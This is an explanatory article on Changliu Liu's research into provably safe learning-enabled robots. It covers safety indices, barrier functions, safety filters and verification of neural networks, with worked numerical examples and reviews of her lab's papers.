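# Changliu Liu's views on provable safety guarantees for robots that learn

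## Liu's case for guarantees beyond test results

Changliu Liu is a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, where she leads the Intelligent Control Lab. According to the lab's *Professor Changliu Liu*, she earned her doctorate at Berkeley in 2017, joined Carnegie Mellon in January 2019, and co-founded the manufacturing-robot company Instinct Robotics and an international competition for software that verifies neural networks.

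Engineers once wrote nearly all of a robot's program by hand. Many robots now contain parts learned from data, such as a neural network that locates an object in a camera image, predicts where a worker's arm will go next, or picks the motor commands. A machine with at least one such part is a learning-enabled system. The usual way to judge a learned part is to run it many times and count the failures. Liu holds that such testing is not enough for machines that work near people, and that their makers should be able to prove them safe under stated assumptions. The Intelligent Control Lab's *Research Overview* gives "provably safe" robots as the ultimate goal of the group's work. Liu states her own position in an interview, slides, course descriptions and talk abstracts, and her statements became more pointed as the robots changed.

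### Testing and verification

Liu (2023) asks "How can we tell the system is working well?" in *Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Control Systems*, a set of slides for a workshop at the robotics conference IROS. The slides show how her lab tests a robot arm that must carry a workpiece to a box while avoiding moving obstacles. A person first interacts with a simulated arm in virtual reality, then the real arm works around a dummy, and finally around a human. The next slide makes the distinction her position rests on, between testing and verification. Testing evaluates one module or the whole system on samples, or uses studies with human subjects. Verification mathematically proves properties of the control system or of a neural network inside it. A test covers only the cases that were run, while a proof covers every case in a stated range, including those nobody thought to try, as long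 as its assumptions hold.

The slides do not quantify the difference, but it is easy to calculate. Suppose a robot passes a person 500 times without a failure, and the trials are independent. If the true chance of failure in each trial is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^500. Setting that equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 0.006. So at 95% confidence, the test result is still consistent with a failure rate of about 0.6%, or six failures a day for a robot that passes people a thousand times a day. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. In the tutorial *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, University of Michigan roboticist Kim (2026) writes that demonstrations of safe control in robotics papers typically rest on ten to a hundred trials. Ten trials without a failure allow a failure rate of 26%, and a hundred allow 3%.

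Even these figures apply only to conditions like those tested. If the person walked slowly through a well-lit room in all 500 trials, neither those trials nor more of the same kind would show how often the robot fails when someone runs or steps out from behind a shelf.

Kim goes further and denies that even a million successes establish safety, since the next run may fail. That standard is severe, because plenty of products are acceptable at three failures in a million. Tests also examine the real machine, with its worn brakes and noisy sensors, rather than equations that describe it. Liu has not given up on testing either. The syllabus for her graduate course, the Intelligent Control Lab's *16-883 Special Topics* (2025), includes a lecture on procedures for system evaluation and testing. She seems to want proofs because tests alone cannot establish safety.

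### A robot approaching a person

A wheeled robot driving straight at a person who stands still can illustrate such a proof. The robot must stay at least one metre away from the person. The state consists of the distance *d* between them and the robot's speed *v*. The **safe set** contains all states that satisfy the requirement, which here are those with *d* of at least one metre, at any speed.

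A robot can be in the safe set and still be unable to avoid leaving it. If a robot's brakes can reduce its speed by at most 2 metres per second each second, it needs at least *v*²/4 metres to stop from speed *v*, or one metre at 2 metres per second. A robot heading towards a person at that speed from 1.2 metres away meets the requirement now, but even at full braking it will stop only 20 centimetres from the person. Kim works through the same problem with a wall in place of the person.

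The states from which the robot can still stop in time are those where *d* is at least 1 + *v*²/4, so 1.25 metres at walking pace (1 metre per second) and 2 metres at twice that. A controller that brakes fully at the edge of this smaller region keeps the robot inside it. This is **forward invariance**: a system that starts inside a given set of states never leaves it. (Terms vary here. Kim reserves "safe set" for the smaller region.)

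A **safety certificate** is a function of the state whose mathematical properties, if they hold everywhere required, prove that the system stays safe. For this robot one can write

φ(*d*, *v*) = 1 + *v*²/4 − *d*,

which is zero or negative exactly in the smaller region. As the robot closes in, the shrinking distance pushes φ up at the rate *v*. Braking at a rate *b* pulls it down at the rate *vb*/2. The net change is *v*(1 − *b*/2), and at full braking, with *b* = 2, that is zero. So a controller can always stop φ from rising, and a robot that starts with φ at or below zero can keep it there until it stands still. A line of algebra has dealt with every distance and every speed at once. Liu's lab calls its own functions of this kind safety indices.

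The proof also makes its assumptions explicit: the person does not move, the sensors report *d* and *v* exactly, and the brakes act without delay and slow the robot at the rate used in the formula. If a heavy load halves that rate, the unchanged formula still gives φ = 0 at 2 metres and 2 metres per second, which counts as safe, but the robot now needs the full 2 metres to stop and reaches the person. If the person walks, even a parked robot can end up closer than one metre to them. Liu makes this point in the slides, where she notes that the robot directly affects only its own state. A proof that covers a moving person needs a further assumption about how fast people move.

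### How the position developed, 2019–2026

In July 2019 Emmet Cole interviewed Liu for the blog of the equipment maker Robotiq about cobots, robot arms built to work beside people without a cage. Liu said in *The Cobot Experience* (Cole, 2019) that cobots were safe because their designers had made them slower and less capable than ordinary industrial robots, and that a realistic view of them began with this trade-off between functionality and safety. She distinguished "interactive safety", in which the robot perceives a person and plans its motion to prevent a collision, from "intrinsic safety", which limits the force if a collision happens anyway.

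In the interview, Liu also said, laughing, "We are worried that robots are not smart at all." She was talking about the gap between cobots and human-like intelligence, not judging advanced AI. Liu did not call for proofs in the interview, but the need for them would come from a method she described, which uses deep learning to predict human motion and steers the robot by those predictions. If a robot is allowed to move fast because it expects to predict what the person will do, its safety depends on a learned component.

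That autumn she taught "Provably safe robotics" for the first time, and she had taught it five times by spring 2025. According to the course description on the Intelligent Control Lab's page about her, safety in a complex robot depends on every component working correctly, perception and decision-making as much as control. The course therefore covers verifying deep neural networks as well as designing controllers.

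From 2022 a CAREER award, the US National Science Foundation's grant for early-career faculty, paid for a larger version of the programme. The abstract, in the Intelligent Control Lab's *NSF Career Award!*, describes programming robots "to guarantee safe behavior even when tasks or environments change". The project uses a "safe guardian", a program that monitors the robot's ordinary controller and alters its actions when they would break a safety constraint. According to the lab's project page, existing methods could guarantee safety given a well-defined model of the system's dynamics, but nobody can foresee everything a robot will meet in its lifetime, some failures lie outside the robot's control, and each new case takes a lot of modelling and tuning by hand. The loaded robot above is a small example of the first difficulty. The guarantee was therefore conditional from the outset. The project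 also plans for inevitable failures, aiming to limit the harm and avoid repeating the mistake.

The IROS slides followed in September 2023, and in November 2024 Liu gave a talk at the University of Windsor called *Certification of AI in Robotics Systems*. (The lab's notice places it at WashU, but Liu's own list of talks gives Windsor.) The abstract, from the Intelligent Control Lab, describes tools that certify the accuracy, robustness and safety of AI components as "essential". It also raises a question about her own methods: "how do we certify a neural certificate?" A neural certificate is a trained network that serves as a function like φ. It can represent far more complicated boundaries than a formula with three terms, but nobody can check it with a line of algebra, and the safety argument built on it fails wherever the network is wrong.

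In 2025 Liu widened her case to include chatbots. On 22 May she gave a keynote called *Steering Towards Safe Human-AI Interactions* at ICRA, another of the field's main conferences, according to the Intelligent Control Lab's *ICL at ICRA 2025* (2025). She gave a talk of the same name at the University of Waterloo. Its abstract, in the Intelligent Control Lab's *Talk@UWaterloo*, describes two problems: a robot must not hit people, and a chatbot must not be led, turn by turn, into giving out dangerous information. She treats both as constraints to satisfy at every step and applies forward invariance to both. Her 2024 syllabus, the Intelligent Control Lab's *16-883 Special Topics*, already included a late-February lecture on safety in foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, with readings on attacks that get round their safety training.

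These are specific harms, a collision or a harmful answer. Liu's talks and teaching do not address whether AI could cause a catastrophe for humanity, so they give no basis for attributing either view to her.

Liu's most recent remarks return to physical harm. "We see that humanoids can hurt people," she says in the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's September 2026 article *Knowing Their Limits*. Cutting the power with an emergency stop halts an industrial arm bolted to the floor, but it makes a humanoid fall over, perhaps onto someone. Liu adds that directing the humanoid to a neutral standing pose first is not always safe either. The entire proof for the wheeled robot could rely on one action, full braking, but a humanoid has no such action that is safe in every state.

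### The gap between control theory and deep learning

Liu gave the fullest account of the problem in a talk at the University of Notre Dame on 17 April 2026, announced in the university's *Scaling Robot Safety in the Age of Humanoids and Generative AI* (2026). The abstract, which the Intelligent Control Lab also published, addresses how to preserve safety guarantees as robots become higher-dimensional and more able to learn. It describes two groups of methods, each strong where the other is weak.

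The older one comes from control theory. The methods named in the abstract are safety indices, control barrier functions, which are safety certificates that limit the control inputs a robot may use, and Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which computes for each state the worst safety violation that will follow from it. These give rigorous guarantees, but they "traditionally scale poorly with system dimension". Computing reachability on a grid with 100 values for each number in the state means covering 10,000 states for the robot above and a trillion for a robot whose state has six numbers. A humanoid with thirty joints needs at least sixty numbers, an angle and a speed for each joint, which makes at least 10^120 states. Analytical safety indices are formulas, so they avoid the grid. The Intelligent Control Lab explains that its indices have strong guarantees mostly because they have few parameters,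 which can also make a robot more cautious than necessary.

Deep learning can handle complicated systems, but it usually enforces safety only on average or at the states it happens to sample. A common method subtracts a penalty from the robot's score whenever it breaks a safety rule in training. Kim calls the result "safety-informed" at best, since a large enough reward elsewhere can outweigh the penalty. Learned certificates have a related problem, including the lab's own. In 2022 Simin Liu, Changliu Liu and John Dolan trained a neural safety index for a simulated quadcopter balancing a pendulum, a system with ten state dimensions. Their program searched for states where the index required more than the motors could deliver, then retrained the index to remove them. The Intelligent Control Lab reports that the index kept the system safe in nearly 100% of trials. This is a strong test result,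 but the lab's research statement says the approach "does not come with any guarantee".

According to the Notre Dame abstract, learned certificates and learned reachability solvers raise new questions "about correctness, generalization, and verifiability". Humanoids are difficult in two ways, because their states are high-dimensional and come partly from learned perception. Even the *d* and *v* in a proof may therefore come from a neural network.

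Other researchers describe the field similarly. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a tutorial, says that machine learning widens what engineers can model and optimise, while control theory provides the structure that secures stability and safety. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026), a paper on robot control with learned safe sets, calls safety for general high-dimensional nonlinear systems an open problem. Liu's diagnosis is therefore not controversial, but she is unusually confident that such systems can be proved safe. Her abstract lists three lines of work toward that goal: formal verification of the neural networks that serve as certificates, a method named λ-reachability for systems of arbitrarily high dimension, and safety analysis of foundation models. She promises to "restore safety guarantees" only for the first. She describes the second as a framework for safety analysis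 and the third as "emerging methods", neither of which commits her to a proof.

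## Mathematical proofs for robot controllers

The stopping-distance formula worked because the wheeled robot was simple enough to write down its exact braking curve. For arms, humanoids and robots with learned models, Liu's Intelligent Control Lab uses a more general two-step procedure, described on its NSF project page. Before the robot runs, engineers build a safety index φ. Every state with φ at or below zero must meet the safety requirement, and in every state the robot must have some control, within its physical limits, that keeps φ from rising above zero. Then, at each instant while the robot runs, a program called a **safety filter** takes the action the task controller proposes and picks the closest one that satisfies the condition on φ. The project's "safe guardian" is a safety filter.

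The lab's project page has two errors. The lab writes that the set of safe controls is "always ∅" (empty), but the method requires that it never be empty. In the formula for robots controlled through force or acceleration, the lab adds the term for the rate at which distance changes instead of subtracting it. With the plus sign, φ would fall as the robot approached a person faster, so the most dangerous approach would count as the safest. The lab's papers have the minus sign.

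### Building the index

Suppose again that a robot must stay *d*_min away from a person. The obvious index is *d*_min − *d*, but distance alone leaves no room to stop. The lab therefore adds a term for the closing speed *v*:

φ = *d*_min − *d* + *kv*

The designer chooses *k*, a number of seconds. If the robot brakes at a rate *a*, the distance shrinks at rate *v* and the speed at rate *a*, so φ changes at rate *v* − *ka*. Once φ reaches zero, the robot must brake at *a* ≥ *v*/*k* to keep φ from rising.

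A robot might have a limit of 1 metre, a top speed of 2 m/s and maximum braking of 3 m/s². With *k* = 0.5 s, it needs 4 m/s² of braking at top speed to hold φ at zero. This is more than its brakes can provide, so the proof fails. With *k* = 1 s, it needs 2 m/s² at top speed and less at lower speeds, so the proof holds.

In the failed case, with *k* = 0.5 s, φ reaches zero when the robot is 2 metres from the person. Under maximum braking, the robot stops in *v*²/2*a* = 0.67 metres, which leaves it 1.33 metres away, well short of the limit. As it brakes, φ rises to about 0.04 and then falls again. The robot stays safe throughout even though the proof with this φ fails, so a failed certificate does not show that a robot is unsafe.

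Even a certificate that succeeds can make the filter intervene earlier than necessary. With *k* = 1 s, it intervenes at 3 metres, although a robot with these brakes could wait until 1.67 metres. The smallest *k* that works, two-thirds of a second, reduces the distance to 2.33 metres. The remaining gap exists because the formula's required distance grows in proportion to speed, while the true stopping distance grows with the square of speed.

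Liu and Masayoshi Tomizuka proposed the general form in 2014. It allows powers of the distance and an extra margin, and it adds rate terms for machines whose controls take longer to affect the distance. They proved that a suitable control always exists if the controls have no limits, so *k* = 0.5 s would have worked with unlimited brakes. Real motors have limits, and most of the lab's later work on φ is about finding parameters that work within those limits. In the abstract of a seminar at UC San Diego, Liu says uncertainty and constraints make it hard to ensure that a safe control always exists.

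In the Intelligent Control Lab's *Talk@Princeton*, she lists several ways to find the parameters, including design rules, evolutionary search and sum-of-squares programming. Sum-of-squares programming turns the condition that a safe control exists at every boundary state into a statement about polynomials, which software can prove by writing them as sums of squares. The lab considers its formal guarantees stronger than those from evolutionary search because it avoids sampling states.

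### What the filter does at each instant

If *k* is still 1 s and the robot is moving at 2 m/s, φ is −2 at 5 metres, and the filter does not change the task controller's command. At 3 metres φ is zero, and the filter raises a braking command of 0.5 m/s² to 2 m/s² but leaves one of 2.5 m/s² unchanged.

Liu describes the safety index as a special class of control barrier function. The lab's original rule, the safe set algorithm, takes effect only when φ reaches zero. The usual barrier-function rule applies earlier, limiting how fast φ may rise while it is still negative and tightening the limit as φ nears zero. If φ may rise by at most −φ per second, the robot already has to brake at 1 m/s² when it is 4 metres away. Both rules find the closest permitted action by solving a small optimisation problem. For many robots a standard solver does this quickly, because the condition on φ divides the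 possible controls along a plane.

The filter can be applied to an action from any source, including a neural network with millions of weights, and the proof requires no assumptions about that network. The proof does require knowing how the robot will respond to each action, which becomes difficult when the model of the robot's physics is learned.

### Proofs about a learned model of the robot

In *Safe Control with Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wei and Liu (2021) dealt with a robot whose only model is a neural network that predicts how a given state will change under a given control. Their method, MIND-SIS, keeps the two steps but needs new tools for each.

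An evolutionary algorithm tries out parameters for the index and counts the sampled states in which no safe control exists. Checking samples doesn't prove that the other states have a safe control, so Wei and Liu proved a lemma that covers the states in between. If every sampled state has a safe control with a certain margin, and neither φ nor the network changes too fast between neighbouring samples, then every state in between has a safe control as well. In their experiment, they sampled 40,000 states around an obstacle and found a safe control in all of them, which amounts to a proof only if the samples were close enough together for the lemma's margin. The number of samples required also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Their vehicle's state had four dimensions, and a state with twelve would require 64 trillion samples at the same density.

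For the filter, they used mixed-integer optimisation, a technique borrowed from neural network verification. Their networks consist of units that pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Each unit therefore acts as a switch, and the network is linear for any fixed setting of the switches. The optimiser treats each switch as a variable that is 0 or 1 and searches across all the settings for the best control. This method represents the network exactly, but in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with the number of units.

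Wei and Liu then ran 100 collision-avoidance tasks. With plain distance as the index, the vehicle broke the constraint every time, because they had chosen starting states that made this inevitable. A hand-tuned index from earlier work prevented violations but left the vehicle without a safe control in 11% of the tasks. The synthesised index had neither problem in any task. To exclude model error, Wei and Liu simulated the vehicle's motion with the same network that the controller used for its predictions. They warn that safety violations may still occur if the network does not match the true dynamics.

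The other limitation was speed. Three years later Hu, Lan and Liu (2024), in *Real-Time Safe Control of Neural Network Dynamic Models with Sound Approximation*, replaced the exact switches with upper and lower bounds on each unit's output. The optimiser no longer has to search over switch settings, but it gets a range of possible next states instead of one, and the control has to be safe for the worst state in the range. On a collision-avoidance task with a four-layer network of 100 units per layer, the time per decision fell from 151 seconds to 0.03. When Hu and colleagues combined the approximation with the old index, the vehicle collided. Synthesising an index that allows for the worst case took 19.4 hours, up from 4.6, and the robot behaves more cautiously.

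Their theory is sound, meaning that the bounds always contain the network's true output. Their program is slightly weaker because it estimates the upper bound on φ by sampling, and a sampled maximum can be too low. Hu and colleagues also state that they have not considered mismatch between the model and the real robot.

### Proofs that only need a simulator

*Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a filter that works without a readable model. It needs only a simulator that returns the next state when given the current state and a control. The filter protects a robot that learns by trial and error, even during training, before the robot has learned what to avoid. According to the Intelligent Control Lab, the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published a version of the paper in 2025.

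They choose the index by a rule that uses only the robot's top speed and its limits on acceleration. For the simplest version of φ, the robot must be able to brake at a rate of at least its top speed divided by *k*, which is the condition from the worked example. When the learning agent proposes an unsafe control, the filter searches outwards from it in several random directions, doubling its step until it finds a safe control in the simulator, and then closes in on the boundary between safe and unsafe. It uses the nearest safe control it finds. If every direction fails, it searches a finer and finer grid, and Zhao and colleagues prove that this search ends in a finite number of steps.

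Under certain assumptions, their theorem proves that the protected region is forward invariant, meaning that a robot that starts inside it stays inside. A second version covers controllers that act at intervals, as all digital ones do, and also proves that a robot starting outside the region enters it within a finite time.

- The robot and the obstacles are circles moving on a flat plane, and the simulator is deterministic and correct.
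- At most one obstacle is critical at any moment. (In a crowd there may be no safe control.)
- Speeds are bounded, and the robot can always produce any relative acceleration and turning rate in a stated range.
- The control interval is close to zero or, in the second version, below a stated bound, with acceleration and turning rate constant in between.

Zhao and colleagues call these conditions easy to meet in practice. That is fair for a warehouse robot among pillars, but less so for a robot around people. The acceleration in the third condition is relative to the obstacle, so a person who speeds up towards the robot at 1 m/s² cancels a third of the robot's 3 m/s² of braking. The remaining 2 m/s² is exactly what the example with *k* = 1 s requires, so the proof would not cover a person who sped up any faster.

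They tested the filter in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks where a robot must reach a goal or push a box without entering hazards or hitting pillars. Across eight environments with five random seeds each, the filtered agent had no violations during training or at the end. It earned 95% ± 9% of the reward of three other safe-learning methods, none of which eliminated violations. In one environment, the method that penalises violations had a final violation score 59% higher than that of an agent with no safety measures.

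The filtered agent did worse than its average when the robot had to push a box among four hazards, earning 73% of the unprotected agent's reward. The best of the other safe-learning methods earned 91%, but it broke the constraint more than the unprotected agent did. Zhao and colleagues also found that reward fell as they increased caution by raising *k*.

Zero violations is a strong result, but the theorem does not quite cover it, because Safety Gym moves in discrete time steps and the index settings in these runs follow the rule for an interval close to zero. Zhao and colleagues showed in a separate toy problem that this difference can matter. A filter that ignored a time step of a hundredth of a second let φ jump well above zero. The Safety Gym filter also had a perfect model, because it tested each control in the same physics simulator that then moved the robot, rewinding after each trial.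 No real robot can do that. On a simulated four-legged robot with twelve control dimensions, the filter again allowed no violations, but each search was slow, taking nearly half a second without parallel computing.

### When the real robot differs from the model

Each of these proofs is about a model, whether a formula, a neural network or a simulator, and a real robot will differ from it. For example, *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026), a paper from outside Liu's lab, reports that the humanoid TOCABI weighed 102 kg on a scale, about 6% more than the 96 kg in its control model.

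How much this matters depends on the margin in the proof. If the wheeled robot were 6% heavier than its model, the same braking force would slow it at 2.8 m/s² instead of 3, which still exceeds the 2 m/s² that *k* = 1 s requires. On a wet floor that allows only 1.5 m/s², the proof no longer applies, though a robot that brakes fully from 3 metres will still stop 1.67 metres from the person. On a floor that allows only 0.8 m/s², it will stop half a metre away. The robot can't use the original proof to determine which of these floors it is on.

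The lab's first approach is to prove safety for a family of models. In *Persistently Feasible Robust Safe Control by Safety Index Synthesis*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2022) assume that the true dynamics lie within a known range, which may vary with the state. They look for an index that leaves the robot a safe control for every model in the range, and their filter accepts only controls that are safe for all of them. A range contains infinitely many models, so the filter starts with a few, finds the model under which its chosen control would most violate the safety constraint, adds that model, and repeats.

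Suppose the brakes deliver between 70% and 100% of the deceleration the controller commands. To guarantee 2 m/s², the filter has to command 2.86, which is within the limit of 3. If the brakes might deliver only 60%, it would have to command 3.33, which is over the limit, so the designer would need a larger *k*.

Wei and colleagues also prove that when reality falls outside the range, the robot stays within a larger region, whose size depends on how large the unmodelled effect can get. In the example, if that effect can raise φ by at most 0.2 metres per second, and the filter pushes φ back down at a rate equal to its own value, φ never exceeds 0.2. An approaching robot may then come as close as 80 centimetres to the person instead of a metre. The result is useful because the guarantee weakens gradually instead of collapsing, but it still requires knowing how large the unmodelled effect can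 be. The analysis also treats the state as certain, so it does not cover a camera that misjudges the distance.

The second reply is adaptation, in which the robot learns about its own dynamics as it runs. *Synthesis and verification of robust-adaptive safe controllers* (2023), by Simin Liu, Kai Yun, John Dolan and Changliu Liu, presents barrier functions that use running estimates of the unknown quantities together with a maximum for the estimation error. The controller can then save its most cautious behaviour for moments when the state moves suddenly towards danger. For example, a robot that sometimes carries heavy loads would no longer need to drive as if it always did. Sum-of-squares methods prove the barrier function valid, but the proof still depends on the maximum error being right.

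For a learned model, that number generally comes from data. On its project page, the Intelligent Control Lab reports that its adaptive models of people and vehicles predicted a set of possible trajectories that contained the real one with "almost probability one". The lab says "almost" because unexpected rare events happen in reality. This is an empirical finding, with the limits of any test. The proof was meant to remove uncertainty, but its guarantee is only as reliable as the measurements used to decide how wide the assumed range should be. Relying on measurements is still progress, because engineers can measure braking on many floors more easily than they can test every encounter with a person, and they can add a margin.

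### Ames's argument that learning needs control

Aaron Ames of Caltech, who pioneered control barrier functions, made a case similar to Liu's in a talk on 20 October 2025 subtitled "Why Learning Needs Control". According to the abstract in MIT LIDS's *LIDS Seminar* (2025), Ames holds that learning at scale has brought impressive performance but also fragility, which makes safety "the key blocker to reliable deployment". Like Liu, he proposes safety filters, which he applies even to black-box learned components. He also uses barrier functions in training to reward safe behaviour and block unsafe actions, much as Zhao and colleagues do with their filter.

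The argument is convincing for the learned controller, since a filter with a valid certificate and a correct model protects against anything the controller proposes. It is less complete when the model of the robot is also learned, as in MIND-SIS, because control then depends on that learning too. Ames's filters face the same mismatch problem as Liu's. Ames supports his framework with extensive experiments on drones, aircraft, and legged and humanoid robots, while Liu puts more emphasis on whether the certificate is valid. Her Princeton abstract covers safety indices that are formulas and ones that are neural networks, and she ends it by naming formal verification of the neural ones as future work.

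## Computer verification of neural networks used in robots

An engineer can check a safety index with algebra or sum-of-squares software if the index is a short formula. A neural network with thousands of weights is usually too complicated for that, so Liu asks how to certify a neural certificate. In the abstract of *Certification of AI in Robotics Systems*, she says that her lab uses techniques developed to verify neural networks in general, and that these techniques have exposed potential failures in robot control and helped to mitigate them.

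### A neural index checked on samples

*Safe Control Under Input Limits with Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Liu, Liu and Dolan, 2022) describes a neural safety index from Changliu Liu's lab for a simulated quadcopter balancing a pendulum. The combined tilt of the two had to stay within 45 degrees. The state consisted of five angles and their rates of change, and the index was a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons.

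To find states for retraining, their program starts from 500 points on the boundary of the protected region and moves each point step by step towards states where the motors fall furthest short of what the index requires.

After training, 99.00% of sampled boundary states had a usable control, compared with 78.68% for a hand-designed index. Between 99.02% and 99.62% of simulated flights stayed inside the region, depending on which controller the index was correcting. Each flight ended just after the drone reached the boundary, so these are success rates per encounter. If encounters were independent, a drone that reached the boundary a hundred times would have a 32% to 63% chance of leaving the region at least once. The guarantee no longer applies once the drone leaves the region, although the drone may not crash.

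More training might have raised these figures without producing a proof. The search can stop at a state that is worse than its neighbours even though a worse one exists elsewhere.

### How a verifier works

A verifier checks whether a network's output meets a given requirement for every input in a given range. In her 2023 slides, Liu names bounding and branching as the two basic operations. A network with a single neuron is enough to show both.

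The input *x* lies between −1 and 1. The neuron leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative inputs into zero, and the network's output is the neuron's value minus *x*. The output must never exceed 1.5. The network meets this requirement because its output is −*x* when *x* is negative and zero otherwise, so it never exceeds 1.

The verifier can bound the output with the least computation by bounding each part separately. The neuron's value is at most 1 and −*x* is at most 1, so the output is at most 2. Because this bound is above 1.5, the verifier can't confirm the requirement, even though it is true. The bound is too loose because it combines the neuron's highest value, which occurs at *x* = 1, with the highest value of −*x*, which occurs at *x* = −1.

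Branching splits the range. For *x* between −1 and 0, the neuron's value is zero and the output is at most 1. For *x* between 0 and 1, the neuron's value is at most 1 and −*x* is at most zero, so the output is again at most 1. The property holds in both halves, which completes the proof.

A better bound would have made the split unnecessary. Over the whole range, the neuron's value never rises above the line (*x* + 1)/2, so the output is at most (1 − *x*)/2, which never exceeds 1. Linear bound propagation carries lines like this through a large network, layer by layer.

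If the requirement had been a maximum of 0.8, no amount of splitting would have proved it, because the input *x* = −1 gives an output of 1. A verifier that tried this input could return it as a counterexample. A verifier can also run out of time without proving or disproving the requirement.

Splitting takes much more computation as dimensions are added. Halving the range in every dimension makes two pieces for one input, 64 for six and 1,024 for ten, and each piece may need splitting again. Exact methods, such as the on-off switches that Wei and Liu used for learned robot models, avoid loose bounds but can be too slow for large networks. Liu co-wrote a 2021 survey of these algorithms, and her lab presented its toolbox, ModelVerification.jl, at a 2025 conference on computer-aided verification.

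### Why barrier functions are harder

For a barrier function, the verifier has to bound both the network's output and how fast that output changes as the robot moves. This rate of change depends on the network's slope and the robot's dynamics.

With the formula used for the wheeled robot, φ changed at the rate *v* − *ka*, where *v* is the closing speed, *a* is the braking and *k* is a constant. With a neural index, the rate is *sv* − *ka*, where *s* is how much φ rises per metre of approach and *k* is how much φ rises per unit of speed. Both *s* and *k* vary from state to state.

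Suppose that in one patch of states *v* is at most 2 m/s, *s* is at most 1.1 and *k* is at least 0.6. With full braking of 3 m/s², the worst-case rate is 1.1 × 2 − 0.6 × 3 = 0.4, which is positive, so the proof fails there. The slopes vary less in a smaller patch. If *s* is at most 1.05 and *k* is at least 0.8, the worst-case rate is 2.1 − 2.4 = −0.3, and that patch passes.

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Symbolic Derivative Bounds Propagation*, automated this kind of calculation. Liu is one of the four authors. They combine linear bounds on the robot's dynamics with bounds on the network's slope. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations*, use a similar procedure and set out its steps:

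1. Divide the state space into a grid and keep the cells that contain part of the protected region's boundary, where φ is zero.
2. In each of these cells, replace the equations of motion with linear upper and lower bounds, allowing for the curvature they leave out.
3. Bound the slope of every neuron in the cell, and multiply these bounds backwards through the layers to bound the slope of the network.
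4. Compute the worst-case rate of φ for each extreme setting of the controls, looking for one that makes it zero or negative.
5. If there is none, halve the cell in every dimension and try again, up to a set number of splits.

The first step can miss parts of the boundary. The program keeps a cell only if φ is positive at some corners and negative at others. If a small bubble of the boundary lies entirely inside a cell, all the corners have the same sign and the program discards the cell unchecked. Zhang and colleagues, who took this step from Hu and colleagues, assume that φ is roughly monotonic within each cell. Under that assumption, such bubbles are unlikely but still possible.

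Another problem is that a neuron that turns negative inputs into zero has no defined slope at the point where it switches. Hu and colleagues use a step function for the slope, zero on one side and one on the other. A strict proof of forward invariance needs a further argument for the switching points. Neither problem means that an index that passes is wrong, but calling it "verified" relies on assumptions about both.

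### Certificates verified during training

A network is easier to verify if it was trained with verification in mind. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, by Yujie Yang, Liu and three colleagues, appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in a journal in 2025. Their networks represent the value function of Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which gives the worst future violation from each state.

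Training has three stages: ordinary training, training on counterexamples from a fast search, and training guided by an exact verifier. One technique speeds up the search for counterexamples, and another enlarges the region that the network can certify. A third aligns the networks' patterns of active neurons, which makes the exact verifier faster.

*Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2024) reports verified value functions for all nine tasks in Cersyve-9, a set of common safe-control problems that the same team assembled. This clearly improves on the 2022 index, which failed at 1% of sampled boundary states. However, verification does not yet solve the problem of model mismatch. Yang and colleagues write that it must account for the approximation error of neural network models of the dynamics before the method can be applied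 to real tasks.

In another 2025 paper, Jiaxing Li, Hu, Yang and Liu verified safety filters based on Q-functions. A Q-function gives a value to each pair of state and action, so a filter can compare actions without predicting where each one leads. The property to verify is self-consistency, which roughly means that an action the network rates as safe must lead to a state that also has an action rated as safe. Learned Q-functions can rate too few states as safe, so the team used a network with a multiplicative structure to reduce this problem.

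The Intelligent Control Lab reports verified filters on four standard benchmarks and calls them "model-free". The term describes how the filters work, but a proof about the next state still needs some description of how actions change the state.

### Scale in 2026

Zhang and colleagues improved the third step of the procedure for networks with smooth neurons, by computing the exact range of each neuron's slope in a cell. Their best results for each system were:

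| System | State dimensions | Hidden neurons | Cells proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 6 | 99.3% | 27 s |
| Simple car | 3 | 64 | 90.5% | 80 s |
| Drone moving in a vertical plane | 6 | 8 | 92.8% | 903 s |

A version of the procedure adapted from Hu and colleagues' code proved 37.5% of the drone's cells in 1,503 seconds. The comparison isn't quite fair to the original because Zhang and colleagues had to remove the parts designed for neurons that switch on and off.

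None of the three systems had 100% of its cells proved, and forward invariance requires a proof for every cell, since the robot could leave the set through any one that fails. An unproved cell may be safe if the bounds are just too loose to prove it, but the verifier can't distinguish such a cell from an unsafe one. The grids also had to become coarser as the dimensions increased, from 600 divisions per dimension for the pendulum to six for the drone. At 600 divisions per dimension, the drone's grid would have had 47 quadrillion cells. Even at six, the ten-dimensional quadcopter and pendulum system from 2022 would need 60 million.

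In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues also bound the network's slope with linear functions and refine the regions adaptively. They verified larger networks than methods based on general-purpose logic solvers could handle.

In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) at the Technical University of Munich got complete proofs by computing the training error from bounds over whole sets of states, so an error of zero is itself the proof. They discard a region only when the bounds prove that the boundary doesn't pass through it, which closes the gap left by checking corners. Their method succeeded in all ten runs on each of the 13 benchmarks, which had two to nine dimensions.

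The average time ranged from half a second to 19 seconds. The slowest system had only two dimensions, while one with nine took 1.1 seconds, so complicated dynamics can matter more than size. The networks in the comparison of designs had at most ten neurons per layer. The systems also had no control inputs, so verification didn't require showing that a safe action exists in each state, which Liu's safety filters require. Nine dimensions is also far fewer than a humanoid's sixty or more.

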